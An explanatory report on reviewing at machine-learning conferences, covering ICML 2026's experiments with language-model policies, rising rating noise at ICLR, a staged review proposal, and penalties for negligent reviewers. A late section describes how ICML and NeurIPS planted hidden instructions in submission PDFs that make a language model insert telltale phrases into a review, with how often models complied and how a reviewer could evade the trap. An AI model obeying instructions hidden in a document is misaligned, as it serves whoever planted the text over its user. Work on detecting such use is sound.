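ICLR's reviewing mandate began the same year as Thakkar and colleagues' trial of AI feedback on reviews, so the trial covered many reciprocal reviewers. The researchers stored no information that identified reviewers and did not compare reciprocal reviewers with volunteers. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received specific, private feedback did not change their reviews. If reciprocal reviewers are less motivated than volunteers, they will be less likely to act on optional feedback. The feedback cost about 50 cents a review and came from a model released in mid-2024, which today's models far surpass.

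### Two rules on language models at ICML 2026

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026, its chairs ran two surveys of past reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use models. About 40% said that a ban on help with writing would hamper them and might make them give up reviewing. Only 224 people answered the surveys, so the percentages are rough.

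The chairs therefore adopted two policies. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use language models. Under the permissive policy, they could use models to understand a paper, explore related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

Authors could require the conservative policy, which banned reviewers from using models, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Any author of such a paper who was also a reviewer had to be willing to review under the ban. The chairs used the reciprocal reviewing duty this way to ensure that these papers had enough reviewers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred to use models and 49.9% accepted either policy.

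These preferences allowed two experiments, which Dudík and colleagues describe. In the first, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random 10% to the conservative one. In the second, they randomised 1,920 reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed models. They then compared the two groups' reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each.

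| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers where reviewers could use models | Effect of allowing models, same-paper comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (-2.5 to 2.5) | -0.05 | 0.03 | -0.007 |

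Allowing reviewers to use language models had almost no effect on scores, confidence or decisions. It made reviews about 7% longer in the first experiment and 5.5% longer in the second. Quality ratings were slightly higher in the first experiment, but adjusting for length removed half of that gain, and the second experiment found no gain.

The first comparison understates any effect, because reviewers under the ban could also review papers that allowed models. Dudík and colleagues report that people with permission to use models wrote roughly 34,000 of those papers' reviews, about three in five. The second experiment avoids this problem but covers an unusual group, since reviewers qualified only if they had no strong preference and none of their papers required the ban.

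Neither experiment measured whether reviewers found more errors. Dudík and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. If reviewers rarely catch such flaws with or without help, similar scores under both policies don't show that the accepted papers are sound.

### When reviewers ignore the rule

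After the conference, 1,486 reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs answered an anonymous survey. Among reviewers who said they were under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Among those with the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% had used it in at least one forbidden way. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), and 16.2% had a model draft an outline or part of the review.

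The true rates are probably higher. Only about 7% of the programme committee answered, and reviewers who had won the conference's top award were overrepresented. The organisers also left out people they had caught breaking the ban, including those whose papers, 497 in total, they had rejected. In a separate test of reviewers assigned at random, Pangram, software that detects AI-written text, classified only 48% of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of reviews by people who could use models. Detectors often label human text as AI-written if a model has polished it, so neither figure directly measures cheating.

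Non-compliance matters because the experiments compared people with different rules, and many of them behaved in the same way. If the rule changed only some reviewers' behaviour, the difference between the groups is smaller than the effect of using a model. A rough correction is

effect of using a model = effect of the rule ÷ share of reviewers whose behaviour the rule changed

The permissive policy raised model use by 69 percentage points according to the survey (from 22.5% to 91.5%) and by about 13 points according to the detector (from 35% to 48%). In the same-paper comparison, the policy added 199 characters to a review. Dividing by each increase in use implies that using a model added about 290 characters (roughly 8% of a typical review) based on the survey, or about 1,550 (roughly 43%) based on the detector.

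The same uncertainty affects scores. The same-paper comparison rules out an effect of the policy larger than about 0.07 points in either direction. For the effect of using a model, the limit is 0.1 points with the survey's figure and 0.55 with the detector's, and half a point on a six-point scale could change many decisions. The experiments are good evidence that switching between these two policies would barely change ICML's programme, but weaker evidence that language models make no difference to reviews.

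Many of those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful AI use blamed their workload and lack of time, and others were unsure what the rules allowed. ICML did not let reviewers ask for fewer papers, so the mandate may have contributed to the pressure. Among those who used AI, 76% said it saved them time. These answers fit Hakobyan's model, in which people who would rather decline to review submit AI-written reports, but Dudík and colleagues did not report results separately for reciprocal reviewers and volunteers.

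The NeurIPS 2026 experiment should show more clearly how reviewers use language models. NeurIPS randomises the papers each participant reviews among three conditions: no help, a language model with little guidance, and a model with more structured guidance. Reviewers use the model inside OpenReview, which logs all their prompts and the model's answers. Participants can still use another chatbot for papers in the no-help condition. They have all agreed to take part, so the experiment will provide little evidence about reviewers who do the minimum to protect their own submissions.

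## What ratings and review texts show as conferences grew

NeurIPS last had two committees review the same papers in 2021, when it received 9,122 submissions. In 2026 it received 30,709, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. To study how reviewing changed in between, researchers have to rely on the ratings and review texts that conferences publish each year. These records are easy to use and cover many years, but much besides the reviewing rules changes from one year to the next.

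ICLR has the fullest records because it also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Two 2026 studies of these records appear to disagree. Arbuzov and colleagues found that it has become harder to tell papers apart by their ICLR ratings. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, found no consistent decline in the quality of the review texts.

### Measuring noise from ratings

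Arbuzov and colleagues used first-round ratings, which reviewers give before they discuss a paper and read the authors' rebuttal. Later ratings are less independent. For ICLR 2023, the estimated review noise was 2.73 in the week the reviews came out, 2.22 two weeks later and 1.31 in the final ratings. The noise in final ratings shows no trend from 2018 to 2025, so a study that used only final ratings would miss any change in the first round.

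In the model, each paper has a quality, defined as whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common. Quality varies between papers with a variance of 1. Each reviewer perceives the quality plus a random error with variance *v*, then picks the nearest level on the rating form. The review noise is *v*. Two reviews of one paper share the quality, and each has a total variance of 1 + *v*, so

correlation between two reviews = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*)

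A noise of 2.73 gives a correlation of 0.27, and a noise of 4.21, the estimate for 2027, gives 0.19.

Averaging several reviews helps because their errors partly cancel. The average of *k* reviews has an error variance of *v* ÷ *k*, so the averages of two separate panels have a correlation of *k* ÷ (*k* + *v*). At the 2027 noise level, this correlation is 0.42 for panels of three and 0.49 for panels of four, compared with 0.52 and 0.59 at the 2023 level. ICLR 2023 collected 3.75 reviews per paper, which gives a panel correlation of 0.58. To match this in 2027, ICLR would have needed almost six reviews per paper, or about 234,000 in total. It had 125,048 by 6 November.

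Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference for each year, using that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews. Each simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, breaking ties at random. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by quality.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Reviews per paper | Review noise | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong | Accepted papers a rerun would accept again | Top-tenth papers rejected |
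|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 3.31 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 4.21 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

A lottery would score 32% on both accepted-list measures, so even the simulated 2027 conference does much better than chance. The weakest papers rarely get in, and most errors involve papers of middling quality.

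The rise in noise from 2023 to 2027 is much larger than the statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval is 2.52 to 2.99 for 2023 and 4.00 to 4.40 for 2027, though the intervals for neighbouring years mostly overlap. The change of rating scale doesn't explain the rise, because when Arbuzov and colleagues merged the levels of the older ratings to imitate a coarser scale, their estimates moved by at most 0.18.

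The last three columns of the table are less certain because they describe simulated conferences. ICLR's area chairs read the reviews and rebuttals rather than simply ranking papers by average rating, and they have not finished deciding on the 2027 papers. In 2025, ICLR accepted about three-quarters of the papers that led on first-round ratings. The model also treats any taste that all reviewers share as quality, so a paper that "belongs" is one that most reviewers would like, even though it may be wrong.

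### Why the ratings separate papers less well

The noise is a ratio, so it can rise because reviewers of the same paper disagree more or because papers become harder to distinguish. From 2023 to 2025, when ICLR kept the same rating scale, reviewers disagreed slightly less, as the variance among ratings of the same paper fell from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell proportionally much more, from 0.73 to 0.49.

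The share of ratings that were clear accepts (8) fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, while the share just below the acceptance threshold (5) rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. The number of reviewed papers grew by a factor of 2.4, but the number with an average rating of at least 6 (just above the threshold) grew only from about 1,000 to 1,520.

Arbuzov and colleagues see the steady disagreement as evidence that overloaded reviewers had not become careless. But careless reviewers need not disagree more, because someone who has barely read a paper can safely give it a 5, which reduces the variance both between papers and among ratings of the same paper. If 18% of reviewers had given every paper a 5 in 2025 and the others had behaved as in 2023, these variances would have been about 0.49 and 1.97, close to the real figures. However, low ratings would also have become rarer, and their share stayed near a third,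 so careless 5s can't be the whole explanation.

Two other explanations are that a growing share of submissions was competent but unexciting, and that reviewers became reluctant to give an 8. Language models may also have contributed. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance, and a finding that ratings in fully AI-generated reviews cluster together and don't distinguish good papers from bad. Nobody has tested whether AI use caused the change at ICLR.

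Most of the drop in 2027 came from changes in how ICLR collected ratings. The share of accepted papers that belong fell by 5.4 percentage points in a year, of which the rise in noise accounts for 0.7 and the changes in how ratings were collected account for 4.7. The fall from 3.9 to 3.1 reviews per paper lowered the share by 2.5 to 3.1 points, and replacing a six-level scale with a four-level one lowered it by 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which change comes first in the calculation.

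The coarse scale creates ties. About 8,560 papers with three reviews had ratings totaling seven, and 7,667 of them had two 2s and a 3. The simulated acceptance threshold falls in this group at any acceptance rate between about 17% and 38%. Even if reviewers made no errors, a conference that used this scale and broke ties at random would find that only 77.5% of the papers it accepted belonged on the list. Real area chairs will do better than this if they can use the review text to distinguish tied papers.

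The number of reviews per paper at ICLR fell in 2027 even though its reviewing mandate was in force, but it might have fallen further without the mandate. In the simulations, extra reviews of ordinary quality help little. Matching the 2026 number of reviews per paper would have taken about 33,000 more reviews, or about fifty working years at three hours each, and raised the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

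### Ratings that change after the rebuttal

Among ICLR 2025 papers that received a decision, reviewers raised 30% of ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5%. They were most likely to raise a rating that was well below the paper's others. They raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other ratings, and lowered 5% of the ratings that were at least 2.5 points above it. After these changes, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper had risen from 0.15 to 0.33.

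That could mean that rebuttals corrected mistakes or that reviewers gave way to their colleagues. Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation in which the second explanation was true. They generated papers of known quality and gave them first-round ratings. To each rating they then applied the change, if any, made to a randomly chosen real rating that had started at the same level and a similar distance from the other ratings of its paper. The simulated reviewers changed their ratings as often as real ones and in the same direction, but learned nothing about the paper.

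Agreement still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real increase. But the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7% for 2025 and from 62.8% to 59.6% for 2024. About a third of the papers that moved onto the list belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced.

The simulation shows that reviewers can agree more while making worse decisions, but not that this happened at ICLR. The remaining two-fifths of the increase may reflect what reviewers learned from rebuttals. Another analysis of the same ratings, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite, found that reviewers raised 27% of ratings when authors replied and 2.7% when they did not. The replies may have persuaded reviewers, or authors may have replied more often when their papers had a chance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, discussion barely brought two committees closer together, which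 gives some reason to doubt that reviewers converge on the truth.

### A staged alternative

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, by the same three researchers, starts from the observation that about three-quarters of reviewing hours go to papers the conference rejects. They propose to give every paper many quick judgments and save full reviews for the strongest:

1. An AI system reads every paper for clarity and basic errors of reasoning, and turns back about 20%.
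2. The AI system drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it.
3. Submitting authors each sort ten summaries from best to worst, which takes about an hour. Twenty people judge each paper.
4. The top 30% of all submissions receive three full reviews each, and the conference chooses from among them.

One author per submission must do this reading, whatever their experience, so the supply of readers grows with the number of papers. The average duty is 1.6 sorting sessions and 0.9 full reviews. At two hours per full review, that comes to 3.4 hours per submission, excluding the half hour authors spend correcting their own summary. If every submission got three full reviews, the total would be six hours.

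In a simulation with review noise set to ICLR's 2027 level, the staged process accepted 76% of the best quarter of papers. A process with three full reviews of every paper accepted 57%, or 53% with ICLR's four-level scale and actual number of reviews. Most of the gain comes from having more judgments. By the averaging formula above, two panels of twenty readers would have a correlation of 0.83 at this noise level, compared with 0.42 for two panels of three.

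This assumes that a reader learns as much about a paper's quality from a summary as from the full text. If a well-written summary misleads all twenty readers in the same way, averaging can't correct the error. A paper with a false central claim may have an excellent summary, so the AI system would have to do most of the checking until the final stage. About 70% of papers wouldn't reach that stage, and their authors would get no written review.

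The researchers used the same kind of simulation to test ICLR's 2027 rule that limits new authors without a qualified co-author to one paper. In the simulation, the rule blocked 3.6% of papers and cut reviewing hours by about 4%, but it did not improve the quality of the accepted papers. The blocked papers were about as good as the others, because in the model a past acceptance is only weak evidence of an author's ability.

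### What reviewers wrote

Conference organisers have often defended new reviewing rules by saying that reviews are getting worse. CVPR cited "deteriorating review quality" as one reason for its 2025 mandate. Zou (2024), in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, linked growth in submissions to inconsistent reviews. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested whether reviews are getting worse by analysing review texts.

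They sampled up to 1,000 reviews a year from ICLR (2018 to 2025), NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and ACL Rolling Review (2022, 2024 and 2025), almost 16,000 in all. Review forms differed between venues and years, so they used a language model to split each review into separate points in a common format. When they checked 30 of these conversions by hand, they found no invented or missing content. They then measured each of three qualities in two ways.

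| Quality | Simple measure | Measure using a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness: how much the review covers | Length | Number of separate points |
| Actionability: whether authors can act on it | Number of requests | How clearly each criticism tells authors what to do (1 to 5) |
| Grounding: whether criticisms refer to the paper | Number of references to sections, figures, lines and so on | How precisely each criticism identifies a part of the paper and what is wrong with it (1 to 5) |

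The overall score is the average of all six measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The lowest-scoring review recommended marginal acceptance, and its full text was "I will add it tomorrow". The reviewer never did.

Kuznetsov and colleagues checked the scores against human judgment using 100 reviews from NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024 that another research team had already rated. The correlation was 0.6. When their own annotators rated the same reviews under new guidelines, the correlation was about 0.5. On 30 reviews that three people rated, it ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 depending on the person. The 0.6 is more persuasive because the new guidelines asked about the same three qualities the scores were designed to capture. This correlation is too weak to judge a single reviewer but may be good enough to compare the medians of thousand-review samples, provided the errors don't change systematically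 over time.

The median score did not decline consistently at any of the three venues. At NeurIPS it fell slightly between 2021 and 2024 and then recovered. At ICLR it rose in 2021 and again in 2025. These changes were all small. ICLR's increase from 2024 to 2025 was between 0.008 and 0.030 on a scale where the typical review scores about 0.24.

Kuznetsov and colleagues offer several possible reasons why so many researchers believe reviews have got worse. Better forms and guidelines may have offset the effects of growth, or reviews may have been better before 2021, when NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review had no public data. The worst reviews may have got worse while the median stayed the same, but the lowest-scoring tenth showed no consistent decline either. Their measures may also not capture what has declined, such as the soundness of the reviewers' reasoning.

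Their last explanation is that if the share of bad reviews stays constant while a conference grows, more people receive one. If one ICLR review in ten were bad, the data would contain about 1,430 bad reviews for 2023 and about 3,490 for 2025. Many more authors would have a reason to complain even though reviewing had not changed.

### How both studies can be right

Three reviewers might write detailed reviews of a competent but unremarkable paper, asking for two more baselines, pointing to an unclear figure, and each giving it a 5. Kuznetsov and colleagues would score these reviews highly. If the next thousand papers received equally careful reviews and almost the same ratings, Arbuzov and colleagues would find that the ratings barely distinguish the papers. Authors would get good feedback, but area chairs would have little basis for choosing among the papers.

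That fits what both studies found for ICLR between 2023 and 2025. Ratings became less informative because papers received more similar scores, even though review texts did not get worse and reviewers did not disagree more.

The studies also cover different papers. Kuznetsov and colleagues left out withdrawn papers, which made up 21% of reviewed papers at ICLR in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Withdrawn papers mostly had low ratings, and some authors may have withdrawn because their reviews were poor. The bias is probably small, since reviews of rejected papers scored only slightly lower than reviews of accepted ones (0.23 against 0.24). The scores for NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review are probably too high, because NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and ACL Rolling Review's data include only accepted papers whose authors and reviewers both consented.

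The text study ends in 2025, before the two largest increases in ICLR's submissions. It is weak evidence about reviews written in late 2026, when ICLR had more than three times as many papers. Neither study checked whether reviewers' criticisms were true or whether reviewers had missed errors.

### Which reviewers do best

The evidence on career stage favours junior reviewers. *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, by Ramos, reports figures from the organisers' opening session showing that doctoral students wrote the best reviews, ahead of reviewers from universities and industry. Area chairs at NeurIPS 2020 also preferred reviews by first-time reviewers, and the selected novices at ICML 2020 received high ratings.

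Students may be better reviewers because they have more time or take more care over an unfamiliar task. But CVPR also set each author's reviewing load partly by seniority, so students may have had fewer papers to review. The student reviewers were also a selected group. According to Ramos, authors were eligible if they had submitted two papers, were first author of one, or had an earlier paper at a leading venue. The figures are second-hand, and Ramos, who works for a software company, does not explain who judged the reviews or how large the differences were.

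At ICLR 2025, reviewers who were less confident in their own expertise made errors about 14% larger than more confident reviewers did. The estimated noise was 3.93 for pairs of reviewers who rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, and 5.10 for pairs who rated it 3 or lower (the square root of 5.10 ÷ 3.93 is about 1.14). A student may write a longer and more helpful review than a professor and still be a less reliable judge of which papers should be accepted, though no study has compared the two groups on both helpfulness and reliability.

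The 14% matters because mandates bring in people who must review papers outside their speciality. Suppose their ratings are as noisy as those of the less confident reviewers, and they take on 40% of the volunteers' work. By the calculation in the theory section, decisions then improve only if β, which measures how strongly noise responds to load, is above about 0.2. The estimate from ICLR's ratings was 0.06, which is probably too low.

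### Before and after the mandates

The simplest test of a mandate is to compare the last year without it to the first year with it. ICLR's mandate began with the 2025 conference, and the text scores rose that year. The lowest-scoring tenth of reviews also improved, while the highest-scoring tenth showed no significant change. A threat of rejection might have this effect because it gives careless reviewers a reason to do more without giving careful ones a reason to change.

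Several other things also changed. ICLR's submissions grew by 61%, according to Zou. The trial of automated feedback ran in the same year and encouraged reviewers to make their comments more specific. Comparing the treated and control groups suggests that the feedback led reviewers to revise only about 7% of all the conference's reviews. But the rise in text scores was also small, so the feedback may explain part of it. Language models had also improved since the previous year. A reviewer who uses one to turn rough notes into a polished review will probably score higher on most of the six measures without having read the paper more closely.

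NeurIPS introduced its penalties in 2025, and its text scores rose too, again including the lowest tenth. But that year's review form added a text box for a final justification, and Kuznetsov and colleagues combined all the text boxes before measuring length, so some of the increase may come from the form. ACL Rolling Review began requiring authors to review in 2024, and its scores were about the same in 2022, 2024 and 2025.

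The ratings don't show a clear effect either. ICLR's estimated noise rose by 0.58 in 2024, before the mandate, and by 0.28, 0.33 and 0.30 in the three years after it began. The mandate can't have started the rise, but it could have slowed or worsened it, since the uncertainty in each year's estimate is about as large as these increases. ICLR changed its rating scale twice after 2025, which makes later comparisons harder.

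CVPR has the most encouraging figures, and they match what supporters of mandates would predict. Ramos reports that the share of reviews rated "below expectations" fell from 9% to 6% in the first year of CVPR's mandate. At three reviews per paper, the average load also fell from roughly 3.8 to 3.1 reviews per reviewer, because the number of reviewers grew from about 9,000 to 12,593.

There are three reasons for caution. CVPR's organisers introduced the mandate because they were unhappy with the conference's reviews, and a better year often follows an unusually bad one whatever organisers do. They also began threatening to reject the papers of irresponsible reviewers, so area chairs may have hesitated to give a colleague a low rating that could contribute to the rejection of that colleague's paper. According to Ramos, authors could opt out without giving a reason, so many of those who stayed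 may have been willing to review anyway.

Comparing reviewers within the same year avoids many of these problems. *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, a forum post by an attendee (root), describes a chart from the organisers that does this. Authors gave marginally lower scores than reviewers who had not submitted papers, and the gap was widest for authors with three or more submissions. Final decisions on the papers barely differed. Authors may have marked down their rivals or had higher standards. The post gives a total of 21,000 reviews, less than half of the 44,831 in the feedback trial, so its details may not be reliable. The session's official page, *2025 Town Hall* (Yue, 2025), provides a video but no figures.

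Average scores can't show whose judgments were more accurate. The organisers could find out more by fitting Arbuzov and colleagues' model separately to reciprocal reviewers and volunteers. They know which reviewers were reciprocal, so they could compare how often two reciprocal reviewers agree about a paper with how often two volunteers do. The comparison would be fairest if they assigned both groups to papers at random.

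## What happened when conferences punished reviewers

In 2025 and 2026, at least four conferences carried out threats to reject papers over an author's conduct as a reviewer. NeurIPS 2025 rejected 11, CVPR 2025 rejected 19, EMNLP 2025 rejected 82 and ICML 2026 rejected 497. ICML's figure is much larger because its organisers had found an easy way to prove one particular offence.

### Missing and worthless reviews

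At CVPR 2025, area chairs identified reviewers who had abandoned their papers or sent in egregiously poor reviews, some of them written by language models. The programme chairs investigated and rejected 19 of these reviewers' papers, according to a forum post, *CVPR 2025 implements strict rules against irresponsible reviewers*. CVPR acknowledged in its rules that nobody could yet prove with certainty that a model had written a review, so the chairs considered only whether the review was highly irresponsible. The rules did not mention appeals.

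The penalty may have affected more than 19 papers. ACL Rolling Review describes the 19 as papers that CVPR would otherwise have accepted, and CVPR accepted 22.1% of submissions. If irresponsible reviewers write papers as good as everyone else's, the penalty would have affected about 86 papers, most of which would have been rejected anyway. But Ramos lists the 19 as desk rejections, next to 18 for incomplete author profiles, so 19 may be the total number of papers CVPR punished.

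The 11 papers at NeurIPS 2025 also seem to have been heading for acceptance, since the chairs mention them among the decisions they had to reverse for reasons they could not disclose to the area chair. The chairs had confirmed that each paper had a co-author who was grossly negligent as a reviewer, but they gave no examples. The rules first gave reviewers a warning and a chance to repair a bad review, which probably kept the number down. The chairs did not report how often they used the milder penalty of withholding reviews from late reviewers. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* gives no figure either for that track, where the same rules applied to 1,995 submissions.

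EMNLP, a conference on language technology that gets its reviews from ACL Rolling Review, was the most open about its criteria. In *New Desk Rejection Practice for EMNLP 2025*, the chairs of EMNLP explain that they punished only reviewers who met three conditions:

- The organisers had assigned them at least three papers at the start of the cycle, so people who stepped in for an emergency were safe.
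- They had submitted none of their reviews, despite several reminders.
- They had neither declared an emergency nor warned of a delay.

Of 13,048 reviewers, 69 (about 0.5%) met all three conditions. Area chairs and senior area chairs had also contacted them personally. The chairs discussed the cases for two months with the editors of ACL Rolling Review and the association's ethics committee. They then rejected the papers, which had already been through review and author response, and barred them from the next reviewing cycle. The figure of 82 papers comes from Sylvia, a forum user who wrote about the decisions when they came out.

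Some authors appealed, asking to remove the negligent colleague from the author list so the paper could go ahead. The chairs and the ethics committee seriously considered this but refused because it would have broken the association's authorship guidelines. They conceded that their wording could have been clearer. In the association's terminology, authors "commit" an already reviewed paper when they send it to a conference. The policy had warned that irresponsible reviewers could not commit their work to EMNLP, and authors might not have understood that this meant desk rejection.

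### The hidden instructions in ICML's papers

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) how the organisers of ICML 2026 enforced the conservative policy, which banned reviewers from using language models:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, which human readers would not see, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
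3. They searched the reviews written under the ban for the two phrases belonging to each paper.
4. A person read every review this turned up, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

Honest reviewers had very little to fear from this method. Suppose an ordinary review happens to contain seven of the dictionary's phrases. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is about

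(7 ÷ 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 590 million

ICML received about 53,000 reviews under the ban, so the chance of even one false match among them would be about 1 in 11,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 1 in 10,000. Because the draw is random, a reviewer with a stilted or chatbot-like style runs almost the same tiny risk as anyone else, which is not true of software that judges whether text sounds machine-written.

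According to Agarwal and colleagues, the method may catch only the most egregious cases, in which a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and pastes in the output. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could delete the instruction, reword the output or give the model their own summary instead of the PDF. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

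The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference and 1.5% of those written under the ban. The second percentage is the fairer measure.

### What the 506 and the 398 count

The 795 reviews came from 506 people, of whom 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The 497 rejected papers belonged to those 398. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that the papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers, and corrected their post on 26 March 2026.

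ICML let one person serve as the reciprocal reviewer for at most two papers. If each rejected paper had one reciprocal reviewer, 99 of the 398 punished reviewers had two papers rejected and the other 299 had one.

ICML deleted every flagged review. When it had flagged more than half of a reviewer's work, as it had in 51 cases, it deleted all of that person's reviews and removed them from the pool. The reciprocal reviewers also lost the papers they were covering, but the 108 others, who had committed the same offence, lost no papers for it. These penalties were milder than the announced rule, under which, as Agarwal and colleagues had explained, ICML could reject every paper by a reviewer who failed in their duties.

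Reciprocal reviewers made up 79% of the people caught, but ICML has not published their share of all reviewers, so this doesn't show that they cheat more than volunteers. They were probably a large majority of reviewers, given more than 24,000 papers and a limit of two per person.

| Conference | Papers rejected | What the reviewer had done | How the organisers established it | Second chance or appeal |
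|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2025 | 19 | Abandoned reviews or wrote egregiously poor ones | Area chairs flagged; programme chairs investigated | None announced |
| EMNLP 2025 | 82 | Submitted none of at least three reviews, without notice | Submission records and repeated contact | Several reminders; chairs heard appeals but did not let papers drop the offender |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 11 | Gross negligence | Area chairs flagged; programme chairs confirmed | Warning and a chance to repair the review |
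| ICML 2026 | 497 | Used a language model after agreeing not to | Hidden phrases, then a human check | None announced |

ICML rejected the 497 papers before deciding whether to accept them. It accepted about 27% of the rest, so it would probably have accepted about 134 of the 497. That estimate, rather than 497, is comparable to the 11 at NeurIPS, and to CVPR's 19 if CVPR would have accepted all of those papers.

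### NeurIPS tries the same method

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared the method with NeurIPS, which hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. If NeurIPS reused a few ordinary phrases across many papers, a human reviewer could write them by accident, and ICML's calculation would not apply. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

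The prompts also caused trouble for innocent authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which made the text visible. He assumed the authors had planted it to influence their reviews and rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading a discussion online. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask may have marked a paper down. Auer also argues that a trap which treats reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Shah reports that researchers overwhelmingly supported ICML's approach. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many reviewers it caught.

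### ICLR threatens, then steps back

ICLR 2026 had no test like ICML's when it faced an outcry over machine-written reviews. In November 2025, ICLR announced in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. Detection software would flag reviews to check, and authors could confidentially send evidence to area chairs, who would identify the offenders. The organisers expected the process to take one or two weeks and promised to report the results.

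ICLR's eventual response was much milder. Its retrospective four months later reports that it ran two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely machine-written. Area chairs could take this into account when they flagged poor reviews. As in earlier years, ICLR would remove reviewers with repeated flags from the pool. The retrospective doesn't give the number of flagged reviews or mention any paper that ICLR rejected because an author had reviewed badly.

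One reason was that ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so using one didn't prove that a review was bad. The organisers did not want to punish people whose judgments were reasonable. Detectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged even 1% of 76,000 human reviews, innocent people would have been suspected over about 760 reviews.

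A security breach probably disrupted enforcement too. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, ICLR froze the discussions, returned scores to their earlier values and gave every paper a new area chair. The original area chairs had to stop looking for bad reviews, and their replacements had to work out how thousands of discussions might have ended. ICLR banned the community members it found responsible for threats, harassment or collusion and rejected their submissions.

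A volunteer removed from the reviewer pool loses some standing. But removal is an odd punishment when reviewing is compulsory, because someone who reviews only to protect a submission may be glad of it.

### How many offenders escape

The ICML case allows a rough estimate of the chance of getting caught. In the anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, while ICML flagged 1.5% of reviews. This doesn't mean ICML caught one offender in 15, because the first figure counts people and the second counts reviews, and most of those caught had broken the rule in only one or two of their reviews.

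The number of reviewers under the ban is a better comparison. Dudík and colleagues report that ICML had 17,310 main-track reviewers. Area chairs recruited 486 of them during the review period, and all 486 had to follow the ban. Of the others, 33.9% preferred to use models, and ICML put none of them under the ban. That leaves at most about 11,600 reviewers bound by the rule, so the 506 who were caught were at least about 4.4% of them.

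The survey left out the reviewers ICML had caught. With them included, about 26% of reviewers under the ban used a model, and ICML caught about one in six of those. The survey probably understates rule-breaking, so ICML probably caught an even smaller share.

Most of those who escaped probably weren't pasting in whole reviews written by a model. Models followed the hidden instruction most of the time, so the method would have caught far more than a sixth of the people doing that. They may instead have asked a model to explain a method or to correct their English, which the ban also covered, or they may have rewritten its output. Some of these uses do little harm to a review. But rewriting a model's judgment of a paper the reviewer hasn't read does as much harm as pasting it, and the trap can't detect the rewriting.

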